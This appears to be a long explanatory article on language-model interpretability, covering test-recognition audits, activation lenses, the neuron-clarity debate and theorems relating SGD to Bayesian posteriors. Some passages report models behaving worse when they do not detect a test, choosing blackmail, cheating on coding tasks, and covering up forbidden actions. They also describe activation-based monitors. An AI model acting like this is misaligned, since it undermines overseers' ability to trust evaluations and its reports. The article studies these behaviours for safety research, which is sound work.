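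A language model preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for identifying a turn from a set of ten. These scores compare one autoencoder with another, rather than with a simpler method such as having a language model read the conversation and suggest what went wrong. AuditBench is a reason to take such methods seriously.

Methods that look inside a network have beaten simpler ones in some cases, but the winning method was usually not an autoencoder. Probes detect known concepts very well, and relevance patching improved predictions when a model's own explanation was missing or false. Prompting remains better for controlling what a model writes, and in AuditBench it was also better for uncovering hidden behaviours. Autoencoders have been most useful for suggesting ideas that researchers would not otherwise have considered, though simpler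 methods have often led to the same discoveries once someone tried them.

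## What interpretation has shown in large language models

When a company investigates why its own model behaved badly, it usually has no known cause to check an interpretation against, because nobody built the behaviour in deliberately. Researchers therefore have to judge the interpretation by whether it predicts something new, or whether changing the part they have identified changes the behaviour as they expected.

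Researchers can understand a model to different degrees. Naming a part means finding out what it responds to or represents, such as a pattern of activity that appears when the model reads a test question. Explaining a computation means showing how several parts produce a particular output, such as how recognising a test leads the model to refuse a request. Accounting for a whole model would mean doing this for everything it can do. Much of the disagreement in 2026 about how well people understand language models came from confusing these degrees of understanding.

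### A model that recognised tests

Developers often check a model for dangerous behaviour by putting it in an invented situation. For example, they might tell it that it works for a company that plans to replace it, and that it has found embarrassing emails it could use as blackmail. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

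Anthropic's researchers tried to find out how much this mattered, according to the company's safety report on the model. They looked for internal representations of the idea that a situation was a test, suppressed them, and reran the tests. In some cases the model behaved moderately worse.

Suppression reverses steering by subtracting a direction from the activation instead of adding it. Suppose the direction for "this is a test" is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's activation is (5, 5). The strength along that direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose strength along the direction is zero, and the model continues its computation with this new activation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves most of the information in place.

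This experiment is more informative than what the model writes about being tested. A model could write that it is being tested and then act on other grounds, or detect a test without mentioning it. If suppressing the representation changes the model's decision, the representation probably affects that decision.

There are other possible explanations. Subtracting a large direction can damage a model, which may then behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random directions of the same size. A harder problem is that the direction may represent more than its label suggests. Blackmail tests are full of suspicious circumstances, so a direction that is active in them might also represent that something is wrong. Subtracting it might then keep the model from recognizing the ethical problem, even if the model's good behavior doesn't depend on detecting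 a test.

The audit was still useful because it gave Anthropic evidence that some test results made the model look safer than it was. The model's answers alone could not have supplied this evidence. The researchers identified a part of the model and showed that it mattered, but they did not explain how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its choice.

In April 2026, Anthropic published similar work on emotion concepts in the same model, reporting patterns of activity that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to choose blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. These experiments are evidence that the patterns influence behaviour, but they don't show that the model feels desperate. McDermott's warning about wishful names applies especially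 to a label like "desperation".

### Translating activity into words

Reading what a model writes is the simplest way to monitor it, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, even if it wrote none of that down.

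Several tools are designed to express this internal activity in words. One, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight increase in each number in an activation would change each number later in the network. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 adds 3 to the model's score for the word "France" and 1 to its score for "Germany". Raising the second by 1 adds nothing to "France" and 2 to "Germany". For the activation (2, 1), the table gives "France" a score of 6 and "Germany" a score of 4, so the lens would list "France" first.

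Interpreting a model's middle layers could reveal a step in its reasoning that it doesn't write out. If someone asks for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a middle layer may represent France even though the model only writes "the euro".

The effect of raising a number depends on the rest of the text, so the J-lens averages the tables from many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average. In a preliminary report, Anthropic describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that produce poor results. The J++ lens was better than the J-lens at finding the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning.

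A list of words does more to label a representation than to explain how the model uses it. When a model is asked for a currency, "France" might appear in the list because the model is using it to work out the answer, or only because the question is related to France. To tell these apart, a researcher could replace the representation of France with that of Japan and see whether the answer changes to "the yen".

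In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one model describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A close reconstruction means the description contains a lot of information about the activation, but some details may still be false, because a description that gets the topic right and one fact wrong might allow an almost equally close reconstruction.

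Lindsey writes that translating activity into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A monitor for rare problems has to be very accurate. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves hidden misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. It would raise about 110 false alarms for every real case it caught. Staff could use its warnings to decide which conversations to investigate, but not as proof of misbehaviour.

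### The cat and car neuron

Most of these tools search for directions in activations instead of studying individual neurons, because researchers had come to believe that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, since unrelated things can share a neuron without interfering if they rarely occur together. If so, knowing what a neuron responds to would reveal little about how the network works, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

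In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had helped establish this view, rejected it in an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that most neurons have related jobs and that people can read them directly. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and earlier worked on interpretability at OpenAI.

Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to poor tools. Researchers had often studied a neuron by having a program create an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on his essay, explains that the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the created images even when the neuron detected something else. Cammarata made the program create images that activated the network more as real photographs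 do. He also examined what lowered the neuron's activation.

This examination showed that the neuron detects a V shape. It activated on foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and jets of water from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. This is a better explanation than "cats and cars", which would not have predicted the flames or the jets of water. A stricter test would change an object's outline while keeping its colour and texture the same.

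Cammarata also reinterpreted a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They had thought the network was storing this information in unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron recovers it. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the original claim required.

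One hypothesis, called recursive generalisation, is that each new pattern a neuron learns to detect builds on an earlier one. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", so the two would seem unrelated to someone who had not watched the neuron during training.

This theory and superposition make different predictions about what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with one layer reduced from 480 neurons to 10. The ten neurons covered broader categories, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition predicts. One neuron responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

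The experiment is good evidence about that layer, but curves at different angles are easy to group together. A language model has to store facts such as a minor poet's birthplace and a solvent's boiling point, which share no obvious broader category. Repeating the experiment on a layer that stores facts would make it more relevant to language models.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with improvements that engineers had developed to help deep networks learn. He judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The new versions were broadly interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. These results support the claim that interpretability depends heavily on design. They are less direct evidence about existing networks, although Cammarata says even the least interpretable neurons in the original design come to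 respond to related things.

### What "90% readable" measures

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". By his estimate, roughly 90% of these poles do a single main job, often along with minor tasks connected to it. About 7% do two connected jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

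The comparison is only a rough measure of progress, since the models, tools and standards all changed. Cammarata warns that the number depends on what counts as a single purpose and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. A strict judge might count these as several purposes rather than grouping them under the ship and its era. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of neurons seemed to have a coherent purpose.

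The audit tool made mistakes too. It looked only at earlier words, so when the *Titanic* neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", the tool sometimes reported an unrelated function. Correcting this mistake makes the neuron look more coherent. But almost any two things have something in common, so a person or program searching hard for a connection can usually find one. A fairer test would give judges a mix of real and random topic pairs, unlabeled, and count how often they called each kind related.

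### Objections and replies

The essay attracted a lot of attention. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the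 overall picture much.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues planned to publish technical results on modern language models.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many of a model's parts a person can name, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole model's workings people understand. Simple arithmetic can produce a gap this wide. Suppose researchers understand 90% of a model's neurons, and that understanding one is independent of understanding another. They would then understand every neuron involved in about 35% of computations that use ten neurons, but in only 0.003% of computations that use 100. To understand those computations, they would also need to know how the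 neurons interact. Hilton's estimate may rest on different reasoning, and there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so neither percentage should carry much weight on its own.

Potts's objection is fair as a criticism of the essay's language-model results, which Cammarata himself calls a working hypothesis. It is too harsh as a criticism of his work on images, where Cammarata made specific claims about neurons that other people can check.

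### Counting the neurons behind one word

In November, Curt Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata released a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It tested how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

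This seemingly simple explanation of each prediction left out an additional expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Choosing the strongest neurons across the whole model, rather than within each layer, reduced the share needed to 12%.

The follow-up tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

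| Model family | Sizes compared (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect label, a person reading one label per second would need more than three days to read the labels of the neurons involved in predicting a single token. The model would be decomposable, in Lipton's sense, but far from simulatable.

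An explanation need not include all 286,000 neurons, since many of them may help with grammar or style rather than the behaviour being studied. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, showed in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can reproduce what the model does. The count is a serious obstacle to explaining a whole model, but a smaller one to explaining a chosen behaviour. It also does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, because a model can use many neurons that each have a clear job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels.

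### Using single neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested whether named neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. The researchers chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and J-lens results. These neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Using a neuron requires no extra training or labels, so it could be a good choice when nobody has collected examples of the problem.

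Examining how each neuron had changed also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If such a model is released, a user might be able to recover what the developer believed was gone.

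These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but superposition may still occur elsewhere in a language model. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to this stream. Because all the layers share the stream but each has its own neurons, the stream has to store much more for its size than a layer's neurons do.

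Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that overlapping features interfere with each other, so using superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Another is that a method for breaking a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components than neurons. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers who study the residual stream would still need tools for separating overlapping features.

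### Two teams change direction

By the end of 2026, neither of the best-known industry teams was waiting for a complete explanation of how networks work. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and favour those where its skills gave it an advantage.

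Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later, less than two months after Cammarata's essay. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, and that safety work now needs interpretability to investigate bad behaviour, catch it as it happens and predict the effects of training. The team still studies how models process information, but at several levels of detail instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

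These decisions are evidence of what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon. They don't show that a full account is impossible, and both teams had other reasons to change direction, including more urgent safety problems. Without a full account, investigators can still find something dangerous that a model represents, but they can't show that it represents nothing dangerous, because that requires searching the whole model. In a model with a million neurons, the roughly 3% that Cammarata does not yet understand would be about 30,000 neurons.

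Cammarata proposes to address the problem of scale by having large numbers of AI agents study neurons and circuits and run experiments to test each explanation. Agents could write a million labels far more cheaply than people could, but somebody would still have to check them. In the auditing experiments, AI agents given autoencoder features often failed to make good use of them.

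## Theorems that connect trained networks to Bayesian posteriors

Interpretation methods start from a finished network, whereas the claim that networks approximate Bayesian posteriors is about how training produces that network. Supporters of this claim often cite theorems. These are mathematically sound, but each relies on conditions that ordinary training does not meet, such as infinitely wide layers or perfectly even noise. How much a theorem supports the claim depends on which conditions fail and how badly.

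### Log loss and label probabilities

The simplest result concerns the label-probability sense of "Bayesian". Log loss, another name for cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For a particular input, let p(y) be the true frequency of each label y, and let q(y) be the probability that the network states. The expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y)

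= −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

= H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are and doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true frequencies.

For the identical scans with a 30% tumour rate, the expected loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.611 for an output of 0.3, 0.693 for an output of 0.5, and 0.765 for an output of 0.1.

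However, training reduces the loss only on a limited sample. If each scan appears just once in that sample, the training loss is lowest when the model gives 100% probability to the label that patient happened to have. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed this problem in a linear classifier with 785 weights, trained on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With only a weak penalty on large weights, it memorised random labels perfectly, then guessed randomly on new images with extreme confidence. When trained on correct labels, it classified new images accurately but was still overconfident.

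A table listing how often each kind of scan turned out to show a tumour would also reach the minimum, so even if a network reached it, that would not be evidence of a posterior over networks.

### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

The next result does involve a prior, which describes the functions that a network computes when its weights are random and its layers are extremely wide. Radford Neal published the argument for one hidden layer in 1996, and two groups, led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews, extended it to deep networks in 2018.

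Consider a network with n hidden units, whose output is

f(x) = [v<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + v<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>(x)] / √n.

Here h<sub>j</sub>(x) is the activation of unit j, and v<sub>j</sub> is its outgoing weight, drawn at random with mean zero. Each unit contributes an independent random amount to the output, so by the central limit theorem, the sum over many units follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) as long as the contributions have finite variance. The same argument applies jointly to the outputs for any finite set of inputs, so the random function is a Gaussian process. For deep networks, the proof repeats this reasoning layer by layer.

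A Gaussian process with mean zero is fully described by its kernel, k(x, x′), which measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together. Here the kernel is the average of v²h(x)h(x′) over random weights. Inputs that tend to activate the same units have a high kernel value, so learning the right output for one helps predict the output for the other.

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to a Gaussian process. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, give the standard formula for the posterior mean, assuming that the observed outputs contain noise with a variance of 1. For a single training example with input x<sub>1</sub> and output y<sub>1</sub>, it reduces to

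m(x) = k(x, x<sub>1</sub>) y<sub>1</sub> / [k(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>) + 1].

Suppose y<sub>1</sub> is 5, k(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>) is 4, the noise variance is 1, and a new input x has a kernel value of 3 with x<sub>1</sub>. The prediction for x is 3 × 5 / (4 + 1) = 3. The prediction for x<sub>1</sub> is 4 rather than 5, because some of the observed value may be noise. For an unrelated input, with a kernel value of 0, the prediction stays at 0. If the variance at x was 4 before the observation, it falls to 4 − 3²/5 = 2.2, while the variance at the unrelated input doesn't change. The posterior is therefore more uncertain at inputs unlike the observed ones, which is a property people hope networks have.

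So far, nobody has trained the network. It is tempting to assume that gradient descent turns a random draw from the prior into a random draw from the posterior, but it generally doesn't, even at infinite width. Gradient descent on a very wide network follows a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. If the outputs contain no noise and training reaches zero error on the single example, the final function is

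f(x) = f<sub>0</sub>(x) + [Θ(x, x<sub>1</sub>) / Θ(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>)] × [y<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>)],

where f<sub>0</sub> is the function before training and Θ is the tangent kernel. Suppose Θ(x, x<sub>1</sub>) is 4 and Θ(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>) is 8. Averaged over many random starts, the trained network predicts 4/8 × 5 = 2.5 at x. The posterior mean without noise is 3/4 × 5 = 3.75. The spread differs as well, with a variance of 2 across training runs and 1.75 in the posterior. Both distributions are Gaussian and both fit the training example exactly, but they are not the same distribution. They would match if training changed only the last layer of weights, because the tangent kernel would then equal k.

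Infinite-width limits also leave out feature learning, an important part of how real networks work. Papagiannouli and colleagues explain that in these limits the network's internal features are fixed before it sees any data, so training can only change how the network combines them. A real image classifier learns new features during training, such as edges and faces.

Papagiannouli and colleagues' own theorem lets the data affect the features. It covers random networks whose kernels differ from the typical one. These networks become exponentially rarer as width grows, and the theorem increases the influence of the training data at the same rate. The posterior then concentrates on the function and kernel that minimise the sum of three terms: the error on the training data, a penalty on the function under that kernel, and a penalty for the kernel's rarity. The paper also proves that this kernel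 differs from the fixed one whenever any training output is nonzero.

They tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer and six training points from a step function. Its predictions were close to those of the fixed-kernel Gaussian process in some places but differed from them at inputs farther from the training data. With 128 hidden units, posterior samples concentrated near the value the theory predicted.

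This makes the theory of wide Bayesian networks more realistic, but only if the data are given more weight as the network gets wider. With the usual weighting, the fixed-kernel limit still holds. The theorem also describes the exact posterior rather than the outcome of SGD, so the difference between the two kernels remains.

### Training noise as a way of sampling

Another group of results is about the path that SGD takes through the space of weights. The Langevin equation, which comes from physics, describes a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions push it around:

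dw/dt = −dC/dw + noise.

Here C is the total log loss on the training set plus a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the prior, e<sup>−C</sup> is proportional to the posterior. If the noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, the probability of finding the particle at w eventually becomes proportional to e<sup>−C/T</sup>, where the temperature T measures the noise.

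The proof's main idea is that rolling and random movement eventually balance. With one weight, rolling produces a flow of probability −C′p, where p is the probability density and C′ is the slope of C. Random movement carries probability from higher to lower density, which produces a flow −Tp′. The two flows cancel when Tp′ = −C′p, so p is proportional to e<sup>−C/T</sup>.

At a temperature of 1, the result is exactly the posterior. If two weight settings have losses of 10 and 12, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second at temperature 1, 2.7 times as probable at temperature 2, and 55 times as probable at temperature 0.5. Sampling at the wrong temperature keeps the same ranking of solutions but makes the ratios between their probabilities too small or too large.

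SGD looks similar because each small batch of examples gives a slightly wrong estimate of the slope. Smith and Le calculated the scale of this noise as g = ε(N/B − 1), where ε is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. With a learning rate of 1 and 1,000 examples, the noise scale is about 32 for batches of 30 and zero for a batch of all 1,000.

If batch noise were equal in all directions and the same everywhere, SGD would follow the Langevin equation at a temperature proportional to g. Smith and Le acknowledge that it meets neither condition. Suppose the loss near a solution is a round bowl, and the noise corresponds to a temperature of 1 along one weight and 4 along another. Under SGD, the second weight will have four times the variance of the first. The posterior is equally wide in both directions, so no single temperature can make the two distributions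 match.

The noise also changes during training. If a network fits the training data so well that the loss has zero slope on every example, the noise disappears. SGD then stops moving, whereas a Langevin sampler would keep moving and visit other solutions.

Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei avoided part of this difficulty by analysing SGD near a minimum, where the noise hardly changes. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that this analysis also needs the loss to be shaped like an ordinary bowl, which is generally false for neural networks. The analysis also covers only one minimum, so it cannot show how often SGD ends up near each of many minima, which is what the sampling sense of "Bayesian" depends on.

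Smith and Le's experiments are good evidence that the amount of noise affects which solutions SGD finds, but not that SGD finds them in proportion to the posterior. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that accuracy on new images peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, as their formula for the noise scale predicts. Penalizing large weights also shrank the accuracy gap between small and full batches.

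Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far weights travel during training. Random movement like that in the Langevin equation covers a distance proportional to the square root of time. In small networks, the distance grew faster than the square root of time early in training and more slowly later.

Researchers who want samples from a posterior therefore usually add Gaussian noise to SGD, with equal variance in every direction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, as the sampler used in practice. The added noise would be unnecessary if ordinary batch noise were enough to produce posterior samples.

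### Singular learning theory

In classical statistics, the posterior shrinks to a narrow, bell-shaped peak around the best parameters as data accumulate. Neural network posteriors don't do this because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it often leaves the function unchanged. The best solutions therefore lie along valleys in the loss, which can cross and vary in width. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe posteriors of this kind.

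The theory compares regions of the weight space by their free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability in a region before rescaling. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. With n training examples, the free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ log n.

L is the average log loss of the best weights in the region. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of good solutions shrinks as the required accuracy gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best, then V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>.

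Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *The Local Learning Coefficient* with two losses that each depend on two weights. For w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. The loss w<sub>1</sub>²w<sub>2</sub>⁴ is zero along both axes and its λ is 1/4, so halving a small ε leaves about 84% of the area. The second solution is simpler in the sense that its weights don't have to be set as precisely.

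The formula for free energy follows from this volume. Each setting w of the weights contributes e<sup>−nL(w)</sup> times the prior to the posterior. This contribution stays close to its maximum while the extra loss is below about 1/n, and quickly becomes negligible above that. The region's total is therefore about e<sup>−nL</sup> × V(1/n), or e<sup>−nL</sup> × n<sup>−λ</sup>, and taking minus the logarithm gives nL + λ log n. The hard part is proving that the volume follows such a law where valleys cross, which Watanabe did using algebraic geometry.

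In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so λ can be read as half the effective number of parameters. In a neural network, λ can be far smaller than d/2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated λ at about 39 for a language model with 33 million weights, compared with 16.5 million for an ordinary model of that size.

#### How a worse solution can win

When n is small, the posterior can prefer a solution with a higher loss if its λ is low enough. This simpler solution is more probable while n/log n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025, *You Are What You Eat*).

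Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated both quantities for a tiny network that has to store six features in two numbers and then reconstruct them. One solution arranges five features like the corners of a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth. It has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. Putting these values into the formula gives the following free energies:

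| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

With 100 examples, the posterior favours the pentagon by about 130 to 1, even though it fits worse. This reverses at about 445 examples, because nL grows faster than λ log n. The formula omits constant terms that could move the crossover considerably, so 445 is only a rough estimate.

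Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that a posterior's bias towards simple solutions could be a problem for AI safety. If a simple solution does what its designers intend only most of the time, and a complicated one always does, the posterior may give more probability to the simple one even when the training data contain no mistakes.

#### Whether SGD behaves the same way

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the tiny network with SGD. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each drop coincided with a jump in the estimated λ. They proposed that a change in the Bayesian posterior underlies each of these changes. This remains a hypothesis, because the posterior changes as examples are added, while SGD usually goes through the same examples repeatedly.

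To estimate λ in larger networks, Lau and colleagues use Langevin sampling to draw weights near a trained solution and measure the average rise in loss. They multiply this rise by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 training images, an average rise of 0.01 would give an estimate of about 46. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that such samplers need many passes through the data to converge.

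Lau and colleagues estimated λ for versions of the image classifier ResNet18 trained with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step over to the next) all led to lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images. The training losses were almost all close to zero, so they could not have revealed the difference. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites several studies in which λ and a model's behaviour changed at the same time during training. Researchers trying to understand a network can use a sudden change in λ as a sign that a new internal structure may have formed.

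None of this requires SGD to sample from a posterior. *Math for AI safety* describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD may not find the weights with the highest posterior probability. Some theory narrows the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) found that Langevin sampling is pulled towards points where valleys cross, and that the pull strengthens as it gets closer. But Langevin sampling adds noise to its updates, which ordinary SGD does not.

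Hennick and De Baerdemacker study SGD itself. They model late training as movement through a porous material, in which some good solutions are hard to reach. According to their theory, SGD settles into a version of the posterior distorted by how accessible each region is. They trained many small networks on an artificial dataset, and SGD reached one cluster of solutions more often than the estimated posterior implied. After they corrected for accessibility, the distribution of SGD's solutions and the estimated posterior were almost identical.

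However, the correction has an adjustable scale, which they chose by comparing the theory with the same kind of results. Adjusting even one number this way can make a small experiment seem to support the theory more strongly than it does. The theory also assumes that training approaches a steady state, and it does not cover popular alternatives to SGD such as Adam. It plausibly explains why SGD might be roughly Bayesian in some conditions, but it does not prove that SGD usually is.

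#### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on the comparison between SGD and Bayesian sampling, made a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse argues that a low λ need not mean a simple function in the ordinary sense, because λ depends on how the model represents that function. Skalse does not object to the theory replacing SGD with Bayesian updating.

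Skalse's example was a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials. One weight sets the constant term, while the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five weights. Skalse argued that x⁴ would have a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the same data point. The example may not work as given, because representing either the constant 1 or x⁴ places five constraints on the 15 weights. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was unsure which of two functions in the original version had the lower λ. But the objection only requires that some model have the property Skalse described, and Murfet agreed that someone could build one.

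Murfet distinguished two puzzles in reply. The first is how any model with far more weights than it needs could generalise well, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the kinds of data people care about. Murfet accepted that the theory had not solved the second puzzle, and Skalse said this was exactly the criticism.

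The two also agreed that the theory may be useful for studying sudden changes during training. Another participant thought Skalse was not concerned enough about SGD. Networks that could learn a general rule for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers instead, and this participant saw no way to explain that without distinguishing SGD from posterior sampling.

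Another weakness is that the formula relies on large amounts of data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the approximation error could be enormous for networks with many weights, perhaps growing exponentially with the number of weights. The formula would then describe even the exact posterior poorly.

### Why common functions must be compressible

Skalse prefers an explanation based on how often random weights produce each function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, applied a general result about compression to this question. If a network with random weights computes a function f with probability P(f), then

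P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK(f) + b</sup>.

K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the kind of network but not on the function.

The proof resembles a method for compressing text that gives common letters short codes and rare letters long ones. Suppose each weight can take only a finite number of values. A short program could go through every setting of the weights, record which function each one produces, and give the most common functions the shortest codes. A function with probability 1/1,000 would need a code of about 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The code, together with the program that decodes it, is a complete description of the function. A function that many settings produce must therefore have a short description. The program would take an impractically long time to run,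 but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the program's length.

The rule for turning weights into functions must be simple, or the decoding program would be long. Neural networks meet this condition because a short program can read a list of weights and run the network. There must also be many more weight settings than functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that there must be many functions, and that the rule must be non-linear and must not mostly produce patterns that only look random.

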